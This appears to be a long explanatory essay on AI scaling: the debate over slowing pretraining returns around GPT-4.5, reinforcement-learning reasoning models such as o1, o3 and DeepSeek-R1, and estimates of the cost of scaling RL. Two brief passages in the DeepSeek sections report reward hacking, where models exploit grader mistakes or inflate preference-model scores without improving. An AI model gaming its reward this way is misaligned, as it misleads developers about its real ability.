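The three reports are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The Information and Bloomberg both described Orion, possibly using some of the same sources, and none of the three published a test score or a loss. "Expectations" could mean a projection from a scaling law, a sales target, or Altman's remarks to staff. The remark about Claude 3.5 Opus comes closest to a claim about returns to scale, because it compares the model's results with what its size should have produced, but it comes from one anonymous source.

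### The replies, and Sutskever's talk

Altman answered on X, "There is no wall." Others at OpenAI replied by pointing to a different kind of scaling. Noam Brown, a researcher who had worked on o1, had told a conference in October that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. This is an argument that AI progress as a whole would continue. It doesn't answer the claim that pretraining had slowed, though it may explain why a company would stop caring whether it had.

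Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who co-wrote the 2020 paper with Kaplan, was more careful. In a podcast interview that TechCentral quotes, he called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain. Platformer points out that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time, though it doubts that a company so concerned about safety would hide a slowdown. Neither he nor Altman published results.

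In December the research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the story about Claude 3.5 Opus, reporting that the model had scaled as it should and that Anthropic had kept it private because it was more useful for producing training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and judging its output. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* finds this closer to a confirmation of the earlier reports than a refutation, since everyone agreed that Anthropic had trained a large model and held it back. OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for its best version of o1, so customers would evidently pay a lot for a much better model, and Anthropic would probably have sold Opus if it had been one. That is a reasonable inference about how good the model was, but it is weak evidence about the scaling law. A model can improve exactly as the law predicts and still not be worth five times the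 price, which is roughly how much more Anthropic charged for its previous Opus than for Sonnet.

Sutskever spoke again that month, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, where he said that pretraining as we know it would "unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He compared its text to a fossil fuel. In 2023, while still OpenAI's chief scientist, he had called the data situation "still quite good", according to Understanding AI. His claim at NeurIPS was narrower and easier to check than his remark to Reuters that results had plateaued. A plateau means that more compute and text no longer help, but they could still help during a shortage if developers found more text.

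### GPT-4.5 arrives, and GPT-5 takes less compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, which let outsiders test it. TechCrunch's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet* identifies it as the model in the reports of slowing pretraining gains. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, the company's standard chat model, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

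| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

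GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark listed, by a wide margin on facts and science. It lost to the much cheaper o3-mini on science, mathematics and bug fixing, three abilities that developers were then competing to improve. Testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons. On launch day Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the figure for professional work at "almost" 70%, which is above that range. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote that "everything is a little bit better", in a post quoted in Dow Jones' *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* (2025).

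GPT-4.5's price made these gains look smaller. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists the model at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times its prices for GPT-4o. OpenAI said at launch that the model was not a replacement for GPT-4o and that it might not keep offering the model to developers. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model.

In Kantrowitz (2025), *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, Chen denied that similar increases in compute and data now brought smaller returns, saying, "we are seeing the same returns." He said that OpenAI projects each model's performance from all the earlier ones, and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection for the next order of magnitude. He added that OpenAI names its models by how much improvement a given increase in compute and efficiency should bring, and that GPT-4.5 fitted what a "4.5" should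 be.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern of ever larger training runs. Epoch AI concluded that September that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but warned that the exact numbers are uncertain. Until about September 2024, most developers had used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New RL methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as beneficial as tripling pretraining compute.

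Epoch AI illustrates the effect with rounded figures, assuming that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If the new methods can match its performance with a tenth of the pretraining, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training, about a ninth of the original total. Epoch calls the factor of ten a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by test.

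This explains how OpenAI could spend less, but not why it did, since applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would presumably have produced something better still. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments, each experiment costs more, and the tasks and data take months to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

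### Why the gains disappointed

By the autumn of 2025, observers had offered four explanations for the reported slowdown: returns had fallen below what the scaling law predicted, the law had held but people had expected too much, good data had run short, and compute had gone to uses that produced larger gains. More than one could be true, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

The claim that returns fell below what the scaling law predicted had the least support. Testing it properly would require the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 on the same text with the same tokenizer, but OpenAI announced GPT-4.5 with test scores and no losses. Sutskever's "plateaued" and Chen's "same returns" are both unsupported statements by people with a stake in the question.

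The best outside test in 2025 came from tmychow, who used Meta's Llama 3 models as a natural experiment. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so most of the difference between them should come from pretraining compute. When tmychow fitted a line through their test scores and extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 fell on or above the line. However, the line is based on another company's models and extends well past the largest of them. A reader of the post raised a more serious problem. Post-training had improved between generations and had perhaps come to focus more on these tests, so a finished model could reach the line even if its base model had fallen short. The test therefore makes a large shortfall unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

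The case that expectations ran ahead of the scaling law is much stronger. The Information compared Orion's gain over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gain over GPT-3, but GPT-4 took around 80 times more compute than GPT-3, while Orion took about ten times more than GPT-4. Under Kaplan's formula, a tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by 11% and an 80-fold increase reduces it by 20%, so Orion should have shown roughly half the gain even if nothing had gone wrong. Users also had a stronger baseline than the original GPT-4, because they had spent two years with improved versions such as GPT-4o, which tmychow estimates is several times smaller than GPT-4 with similar or better performance.

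However, Bloomberg's sources compared Orion with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was also a half step by OpenAI's naming, and still found Orion disappointing. The disappointed people also worked at the companies, where they could see the projections. Chen and the anonymous staff could all be right if the projection was for loss or average scores while the company had hoped for better coding. Orion reportedly fell short on coding, and customers were choosing Claude for that work.

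The data-shortage argument follows from Hoffmann's formula, under which 100 times the compute requires about ten times the text. Kaplan's allocation would have required only about 3.5 times. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with one trillion parameters would train best on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. GPT-3 and most of the largest models before Chinchilla had trained on about 300 billion.

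A developer who cannot find more text can still enlarge the model, but the same compute then reduces the loss by less. Starting from Chinchilla, ten times the compute removes 29% of the loss above the floor if it is split between more text and a larger model, and 18% if it all goes into a larger model. No increase in size can remove the data penalty, which is two-thirds of Chinchilla's loss above the floor. To outsiders, it would look as if more compute had stopped helping, even though the formula still held.

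How far this happened to Orion is uncertain. Two of Bloomberg's sources blamed its weak coding partly on too little code to train on, and its reliance on text from older models also suggests a shortage. But GPT-4.5's knowledge of facts improved more than almost anything else, which suggests that text in general had not run out. The Decoder noted at the launch that the smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4.5 in many areas, that GPT-4.5's knowledge stopped at October 2023, and that developers had since made many advances in synthetic data. These facts fit a shortage of the right kind of data better than a shortage of data overall. Making better data could partly remedy such a shortage, and it takes effort and compute but not another internet's worth of text.

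The spending record most directly supports the idea that compute went elsewhere. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI, while compute in the very largest runs grew fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat smaller rivals. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on research compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and most of its compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

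Orion finished its first round of training in the same month that o1-preview came out, and from then on pretraining had to compete with RL for funding. That competition can't be why Orion disappointed in 2024, since OpenAI did spend the compute on it, but it helps explain why nobody quickly followed it with a model ten times larger.

Companies also lacked enough chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 of the best chips for months, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work, and it had already had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because one was not big enough. Increasing training compute 100-fold every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which Josh You thought unrealistic. Even a 100-fold increase every three years would require nearly fivefold annual growth.

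The choice to make GPT-5 smaller is, on its own, weak evidence about pretraining, because a company would move money to RL either if pretraining had stopped working or if RL gave larger gains for the money. The difference would show once the cheap gains from RL run out. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected pretraining to return at that point, and You's forecast was for a 10^27 FLOP run in 2027. Epoch AI thought that post-training couldn't keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year, and that the next GPT would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

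## September 2024 to mid-2025: reinforcement learning and longer thinking as new uses of compute

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a reasoning model that the company had improved with large-scale RL rather than a larger pretraining run. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the training method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results, along with the model, so outsiders could see how much RL had added and how much had come from the base model.

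### OpenAI's two charts

OpenAI's main evidence was two scatter plots of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL training, and the other against the compute used to think about each question. In both, accuracy rises steadily as compute increases on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI wrote that o1 "consistently improves" with more of either kind of compute, and that the limits on scaling them differ substantially from those on pretraining.

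The charts, published two months before the press began reporting trouble with pretraining, showed two more quantities that a company could pay to increase. OpenAI did not give the amounts of compute, so the charts did not show what an increase would cost, and later estimates of the slopes rely on reading them off the images. Both charts also cover only one exam, whose answers are whole numbers that a program can check. OpenAI's other results, for one answer per question, give a better idea of how widely performance improved.

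| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile among human competitors) | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The gains are very large in mathematics and programming and small on MMLU, where GPT-4o had little room to improve. Human testers strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. The benchmark comparison changes both the model and the thinking time, since OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum thinking time. Using more compute per question raised o1's AIME score to 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and to 93% when a trained scoring function picked among 1,000. The same majority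 vote raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

### One round of RL, step by step

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's training method in enough detail to follow a single step. The algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, and the "group" is a set of attempts at the same question.

1. The model receives 32 questions with known answers and writes 16 separate attempts at each. Some randomness in choosing each token makes the attempts differ.
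2. A program checks each attempt. A maths answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, and code has to pass a set of hidden tests. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to attempts that put their reasoning and answer in the required format.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same question. Its score, called the advantage, is A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.
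4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make every token in the above-average attempts more probable and every token in the below-average ones less probable. It caps the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.
5. The adjusted model attempts a new set of questions.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and that all of them follow the format. The mean reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a success has the strongest effect when it is rare. If all 16 attempts are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

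Training gives every token in a correct attempt the same credit, including any wrong turn that the model later reversed. This works over many attempts because steps become more likely on average if they appear more often in correct attempts, and less likely if they appear more often in wrong ones. DeepSeek also tried having a second model grade each step, but gave up because a step is hard to define, a grader is hard to train, and the model being trained learns to exploit the grader's mistakes.

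In RL the model learns from its own attempts instead of the human-written text used in pretraining. RL therefore gets around the shortage of text that Sutskever had described, but it needs questions whose answers a program can check and compute to generate the attempts. DeepSeek used 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, plus bug-fixing tasks. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not check them reliably.

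### DeepSeek-R1, from base model to finished product

DeepSeek first applied this procedure directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It skipped the usual stage of training on examples of good answers, reasoning that human examples might restrict what the model would try. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

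The model's answers grew longer throughout training, though DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, which is consistent with the model having learned to go back over its work. DeepSeek initially limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens. When it doubled the limit after step 8,200, answer length and accuracy both jumped, an early sign that much of what RL taught the model was how to use more thinking.

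R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and it often ignored instructions about format. DeepSeek therefore started again from the same base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. **A few thousand worked examples.** DeepSeek took correct solutions from R1-Zero, had people and another model rewrite them in a readable, conversational style, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
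2. **RL on checkable tasks.** The procedure was the one above, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. **About 800,000 examples.** Roughly 600,000 were successful reasoning attempts by the model from stage 2, and the rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. DeepSeek's settings have this fine-tuning start from the base model once more, although the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it as continuing from the model of stage 2.
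4. **RL on everything.** Programs checked the reasoning tasks, and models trained to predict human preferences scored the general ones.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, gives the scores after each stage. The table also includes DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, built from the same base.

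| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

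RL raised the AIME score by 62 points over the untouched base model, but by only about 40 over V3. V3 already had some of the benefit of reasoning training because, as Epoch AI points out, DeepSeek had partly trained it on the output of an early R1 built on an older base.

The 2024 exam questions could also have been in the model's pretraining data. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that overlapped with mathematics tests, but it concedes that this filter cannot catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better test because it appeared after DeepSeek had trained R1. R1 averaged 11.3 questions out of 15, compared with 12.0 for o1, 3.3 for V3 and 2.0 for GPT-4o. Most of the gain therefore remains on questions the model could not have memorised.

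RL did much less where checking was slow or unreliable. R1 scored only seven points higher than V3 on SWE-bench Verified. Running the tests for a software project takes so long that DeepSeek had done little RL on such tasks. For writing and general helpfulness, DeepSeek had to rely on the preference models, and it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of stage 4. When it used them for longer, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests, because the model had learned to get higher scores from the preference models without improving.

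The paper puts the training of R1-Zero and R1, including the generation of examples, at only 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Training V3 had taken about 2.8 million hours on the same kind of chip, so the reasoning stages added roughly 5%. The figure leaves out preliminary experiments on a smaller model and failed attempts, but R1 is still a documented case of RL starting from a very small share of total compute. Others soon copied the approach, and an outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) said R1 had been "quite influential".

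### o3: ten times the RL compute

OpenAI released o1's successor, o3, in April 2025. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it had increased both RL training compute and thinking at the time of use by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. By its figures, o3 scored 92% without tools on the 2024 AIME, up from 74% for o1, and 83% on GPQA Diamond, up from 78%.

So the upward trend in the o1 charts continued through the next tenfold increase. But o3's results don't show which of the two increases produced the gain, because OpenAI made them together. OpenAI may also have changed the base model. Epoch AI considers it plausible that o3, like o1, was built on GPT-4o, but very possible that OpenAI used the newer GPT-4.1 instead. Separating the effects requires a reasoning model that outsiders can run at several lengths of thought, and a reasonable guess about its base model.

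### Better thinking or longer thinking

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, comes close to meeting both conditions. Users can set how many tokens it may spend on thinking, or turn extended thinking off. Anthropic called the version without extended thinking an upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Ord, following Epoch AI, assumed that 3.7 Sonnet was built from the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet.

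Ord plotted 3.7 Sonnet's test scores at its various settings against the average number of tokens it wrote, and drew a line through them. On the same chart, 3.5 Sonnet fell a little below the line. The vertical gap is how much better the RL-trained model does with the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line to longer chains of thought.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
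|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (the hardest problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice exams in the AIME's style) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest chains of thought on MATH were about 30 times as long as 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and on GPQA Diamond they were more than ten times as long. Ord concludes that most of the gains from reasoning models came from using more compute each time a model is run.

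The figures cover only one pair of models from one company on three tests, two of them in mathematics. If Anthropic also improved 3.7 Sonnet in ways unrelated to RL, the true gain from RL at equal length is even smaller, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion. A straight line also can't be right near 0% or 100%. Ord accepts that this partly explains the 92% for the mock AIME, but he found that the gain from longer chains was still much larger when he used S-shaped curves.

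A more serious difficulty is that the two gains are not independent, because RL makes the longer chains useful. DeepSeek tested R1 and GPT-4o on 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 output tokens. Taking a majority vote among 16 of GPT-4o's answers uses about 11,400 tokens, more than R1, but barely raised the score. DeepSeek attributes this to the 16 answers being generated independently, so none can correct a mistake in another.

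The split therefore depends on which change comes first. Ord applies RL first, at a fixed length, and then lengthens the chains, so lengthening gets most of the credit. Lengthening the old model's answers first would probably gain little, and RL would then get most of the credit for the same total. The vote uses tokens inefficiently, so it gives only a rough idea of what a model without RL could do with a long chain of thought. Ord's order is the right one for working out the cost, because it shows how much of the improvement disappears when the budget per answer returns to its old level, but it doesn't show that RL contributed little.

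### What the reasoning step was worth in pretraining compute

Epoch AI instead estimated how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a quantity it calls the compute-equivalent gain.

1. Collect the training compute and test scores of a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for each amount of pretraining compute.
3. Find the point on the curve where the score equals the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute, C*.
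4. Divide by the compute C that the developer spent on the model without reasoning training.

The gain is then C*/C. As an invented example, suppose the curve gives 50% at one unit of compute, 65% at three units and 75% at ten. If a one-unit model scores 75% after reasoning training, the gain is 10. If the same model thinks for less time and scores 65%, the gain is 3.

Epoch AI estimated that o1's improvement over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond was equivalent to using about 9 times as much pretraining compute. Across several pairs of models and three science and mathematics tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Epoch thinks the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from, so on these tests the reasoning training generally replaced much more pretraining compute than it used.

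The range is wide because Epoch had few data points, some of which may reflect leaked test questions, and had to guess which models were related. It could not fit a usable curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok. It also ignored other improvements in pretraining methods, which could make the estimates too low. The largest values are hypothetical, since nobody has enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than those of 2025. The gain also depends on how long the model thinks, as in the invented example, so the estimate is for RL combined with a token budget.

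Epoch tried to divide the Claude estimate between reasoning training and longer thinking by comparing 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and found that they contributed about equally. Their effects multiply, so a tenfold total gain would mean about threefold from each. This differs from Ord's result for two reasons. Even with extended thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to reasoning training, while Ord removes it. Epoch also measures gains in multiples of compute, while Ord uses percentage points. Near the bottom of an S-shaped curve, a threefold increase in compute may add only a few points, and the next threefold increase many more. Ord's figures are the better guide to how the gains split because they correct for the extra tokens.

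GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, offers a rough check on Epoch's central estimate. Its GPQA score was not far below o1's, roughly as expected if the reasoning step were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. On the 2024 AIME it scored only half as much as o1, so the reasoning step was worth far more than that in competition math. A single multiple doesn't show this variation across benchmarks, which also includes SimpleQA's factual questions, where GPT-4.5 easily beat the 47% that DeepSeek lists for o1 and the reasoning step was therefore worth less than a tenfold increase.

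Epoch found a similar pattern across its collection of tests. Reasoning models did no better than their counterparts on about 10% of the tests and scored more than five points higher on most of the others. Their advantage was small in writing fiction and guessing where someone took a photograph, but large in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch suspects that ease of checking explains much of this difference, but notes exceptions, such as o1 beating GPT-4.5 on a test of creative, open-ended answers. Most published tests have easily checked answers, so an average over them probably overstates how generally useful reasoning models are.

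### Why the base model still matters

The RL procedure can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. Suppose a model solves a type of problem on 15% of its attempts, roughly V3-Base's starting rate on the AIME. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.85^16, or 93%, so nearly every problem gives the algorithm something to reinforce. At a success rate of 1% the chance falls to 15%, and at 0.1% to under 2%. A weak base model therefore uses almost all of its RL compute on problems from which it learns nothing.

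DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. Their answers tended to become repetitive as they grew longer. Gains appeared only in models with 32 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's success partly to the large amount of mathematics and code in V3-Base's pretraining data, which allowed the model to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

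RL also improved the reasoning of a small model. DeepSeek ran about 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that had specialised in mathematics during pretraining. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. The experiment also tested whether gains from RL depended on reasoning learned from OpenAI's models. V3-Base might have learned some of its reasoning that way, because its pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by those models. Alibaba had released Qwen2-Math-7B before o1 existed, so o1's reasoning can't explain its improvement.

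The clearest comparison is between R1-Zero and a model that DeepSeek trained in nearly the same way from Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model. After more than 10,000 steps with the same number of questions and attempts per step, the smaller model scored 47.0% on the AIME and R1-Zero scored 77.9%. R1-Zero also trained on logic puzzles and had a higher length limit towards the end, but these differences are unlikely to account for all of the 31-point gap.

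DeepSeek then fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's 800,000 examples, without using RL on them. In this process, called distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one. Since all the smaller models were trained on the same examples, the differences in their results come mainly from their base models.

| Base model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |
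| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| R1 itself, 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model's score of 72.6% complicates the argument, because RL had raised the same base only to 47.0%. The small network could evidently do much of the reasoning, but RL on that base had not produced it. Part of a strong base's contribution is therefore finding good solutions, which other models can then learn with little compute. Distillation still depends on a strong base, since someone has to train the model that the others imitate.

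Factual knowledge depends more directly on the base model. On SimpleQA, R1 scored 30.1% and V3-Base scored 20.1%, so the ten-point gain came after pretraining. But o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 63.6% on the 2024 AIME and only 7.0% on SimpleQA. Long thinking can help a model work out an answer, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned unless the model can search for it.

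RL and pretraining may compete for a company's budget, but each makes the other more useful. If a company never improved its base models, more RL would eventually add little. DeepSeek expects further progress to need both stronger base models and more RL. Its experiments stop at 671 billion parameters, so they can't show how much more RL could achieve with a base model ten times larger.

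## 2025 and 2026: how far the new kinds of scaling go, and what they cost

DeepSeek's RL took only about a twentieth as much compute as the pretraining before it, so companies had a lot of room to scale it up. OpenAI had raised RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025), Epoch AI wrote that if companies kept multiplying RL compute by ten every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow down too.

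### The forecast and what followed

The forecast depends on how fast the gap closes. RL compute that grows tenfold every four months grows 1,000-fold a year, while the largest training runs grow fourfold, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 250 a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would close in about ten months and a thousandfold gap in about fifteen. After that, RL compute would grow only about fourfold a year, in line with the largest training runs.

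Epoch had little information about the size of the gap. It put the cost of DeepSeek-R1's RL at about 20% of the cost of pretraining. The figure was less than 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, but both had first learned from examples written by other reasoning models, so they were a poor guide to o1 or o3. Dario Amodei had written in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions.

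The estimate for R1 was too high. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL for R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, which is close to what DeepSeek's own accounts imply. But a fivefold error hardly affects the forecast, because RL compute growing tenfold every four months makes up the difference in about three months.

A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the model had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, sooner than Epoch had expected a company to reach that point. For the other companies, the best evidence is an outside estimate by Toby Ord, who thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. In February 2026, answering questions in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he thought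 that RL compute could still grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining.

If he was right, RL compute had not kept growing as fast as it did from o1 to o3. Ten months at that pace would have multiplied it about 300 times, and even from R1's 4% that would have taken it to more than ten times the pretraining compute. Epoch had warned that growth might slow because RL needs many varied, difficult problems with checkable answers, and companies might not find or write them fast enough. It also warned that the experiments needed to find good problems and rewards might cost far more than the final run.

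### Ord's estimate of what RL compute buys

Epoch had forecast how long RL compute could grow quickly. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, Ord examined how much that growth had improved models. He worked out that the unnumbered compute axes on OpenAI's two AIME charts for o1 both covered almost exactly a hundredfold range, which let him compare the slopes. He then did the same with a chart from the launch of o3, which used another version of the AIME and showed RL compute over a much wider range.

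| What increased | Increase | AIME accuracy | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute, o1 | 100 times | about 20% to 80% | 30 |
| RL compute, o1 | 100 times | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| RL compute, o1 and then o3 | 10,000 times | about 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

A tenfold increase in RL compute therefore added about half as many points as a tenfold increase in thinking, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much thinking, or 10,000 times as much RL compute if the RL slope is exactly half. The RL figure is sensitive to small differences in reading the chart, and a slope of 16.5 points per tenfold increase gives about 4,300 times instead.

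Ord found that scores elsewhere also commonly climb from 20% to 80% with 100 times as much thinking, especially on tests that need a lot of reasoning, though some models level off earlier. If a tenfold increase in RL improves scores as much as a 3.2-fold increase in thinking (the square root of 10), o1 should need about 3 times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. OpenAI's charts of score against tokens agree with this. They also show o3 needing about 3 times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on bug fixing and graduate-level science. The GPT-5 comparison can't confirm the pattern, though, because OpenAI hasn't said how much RL compute GPT-5 used, and Ord inferred a further tenfold increase from the pattern itself.

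To express this in GPT generations, he combined three rough figures:

1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before.
2. Two earlier estimates, one of them from a 2021 study of programs that play a board game, suggest that it takes about 1,000 times as much test-time compute to match 100 times as much training compute.
3. RL needs twice as many tenfolds as thinking, so three tenfolds of thinking become six of RL, or a million times as much RL compute.

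Small errors in these ratios change the result a lot because the ratios are in the exponent. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as thinking, instead of twice as many, the required scale-up would be about 30,000 times instead of a million. Even then, another GPT-sized step from RL alone would be out of reach, at least for now. Ord illustrates the million-fold figure with Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips. Scaling that up a million times would mean replacing every chip with five new data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity.

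### Nearly free at first, then almost full price

On these numbers RL is a very inefficient way to use compute, yet companies were right to spend more on it, because they had started from almost nothing. With pretraining compute set to 1, and RL starting at a hundredth of that, each tenfold increase in RL has this effect on the total:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Rise in the total from the last tenfold |
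|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the second row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. About a tenth more training compute gave the same improvement as making every answer three times as long, which would have roughly tripled the cost of running the model. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord concluded in October 2025 that a further tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 might bring another jump in reasoning, but would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

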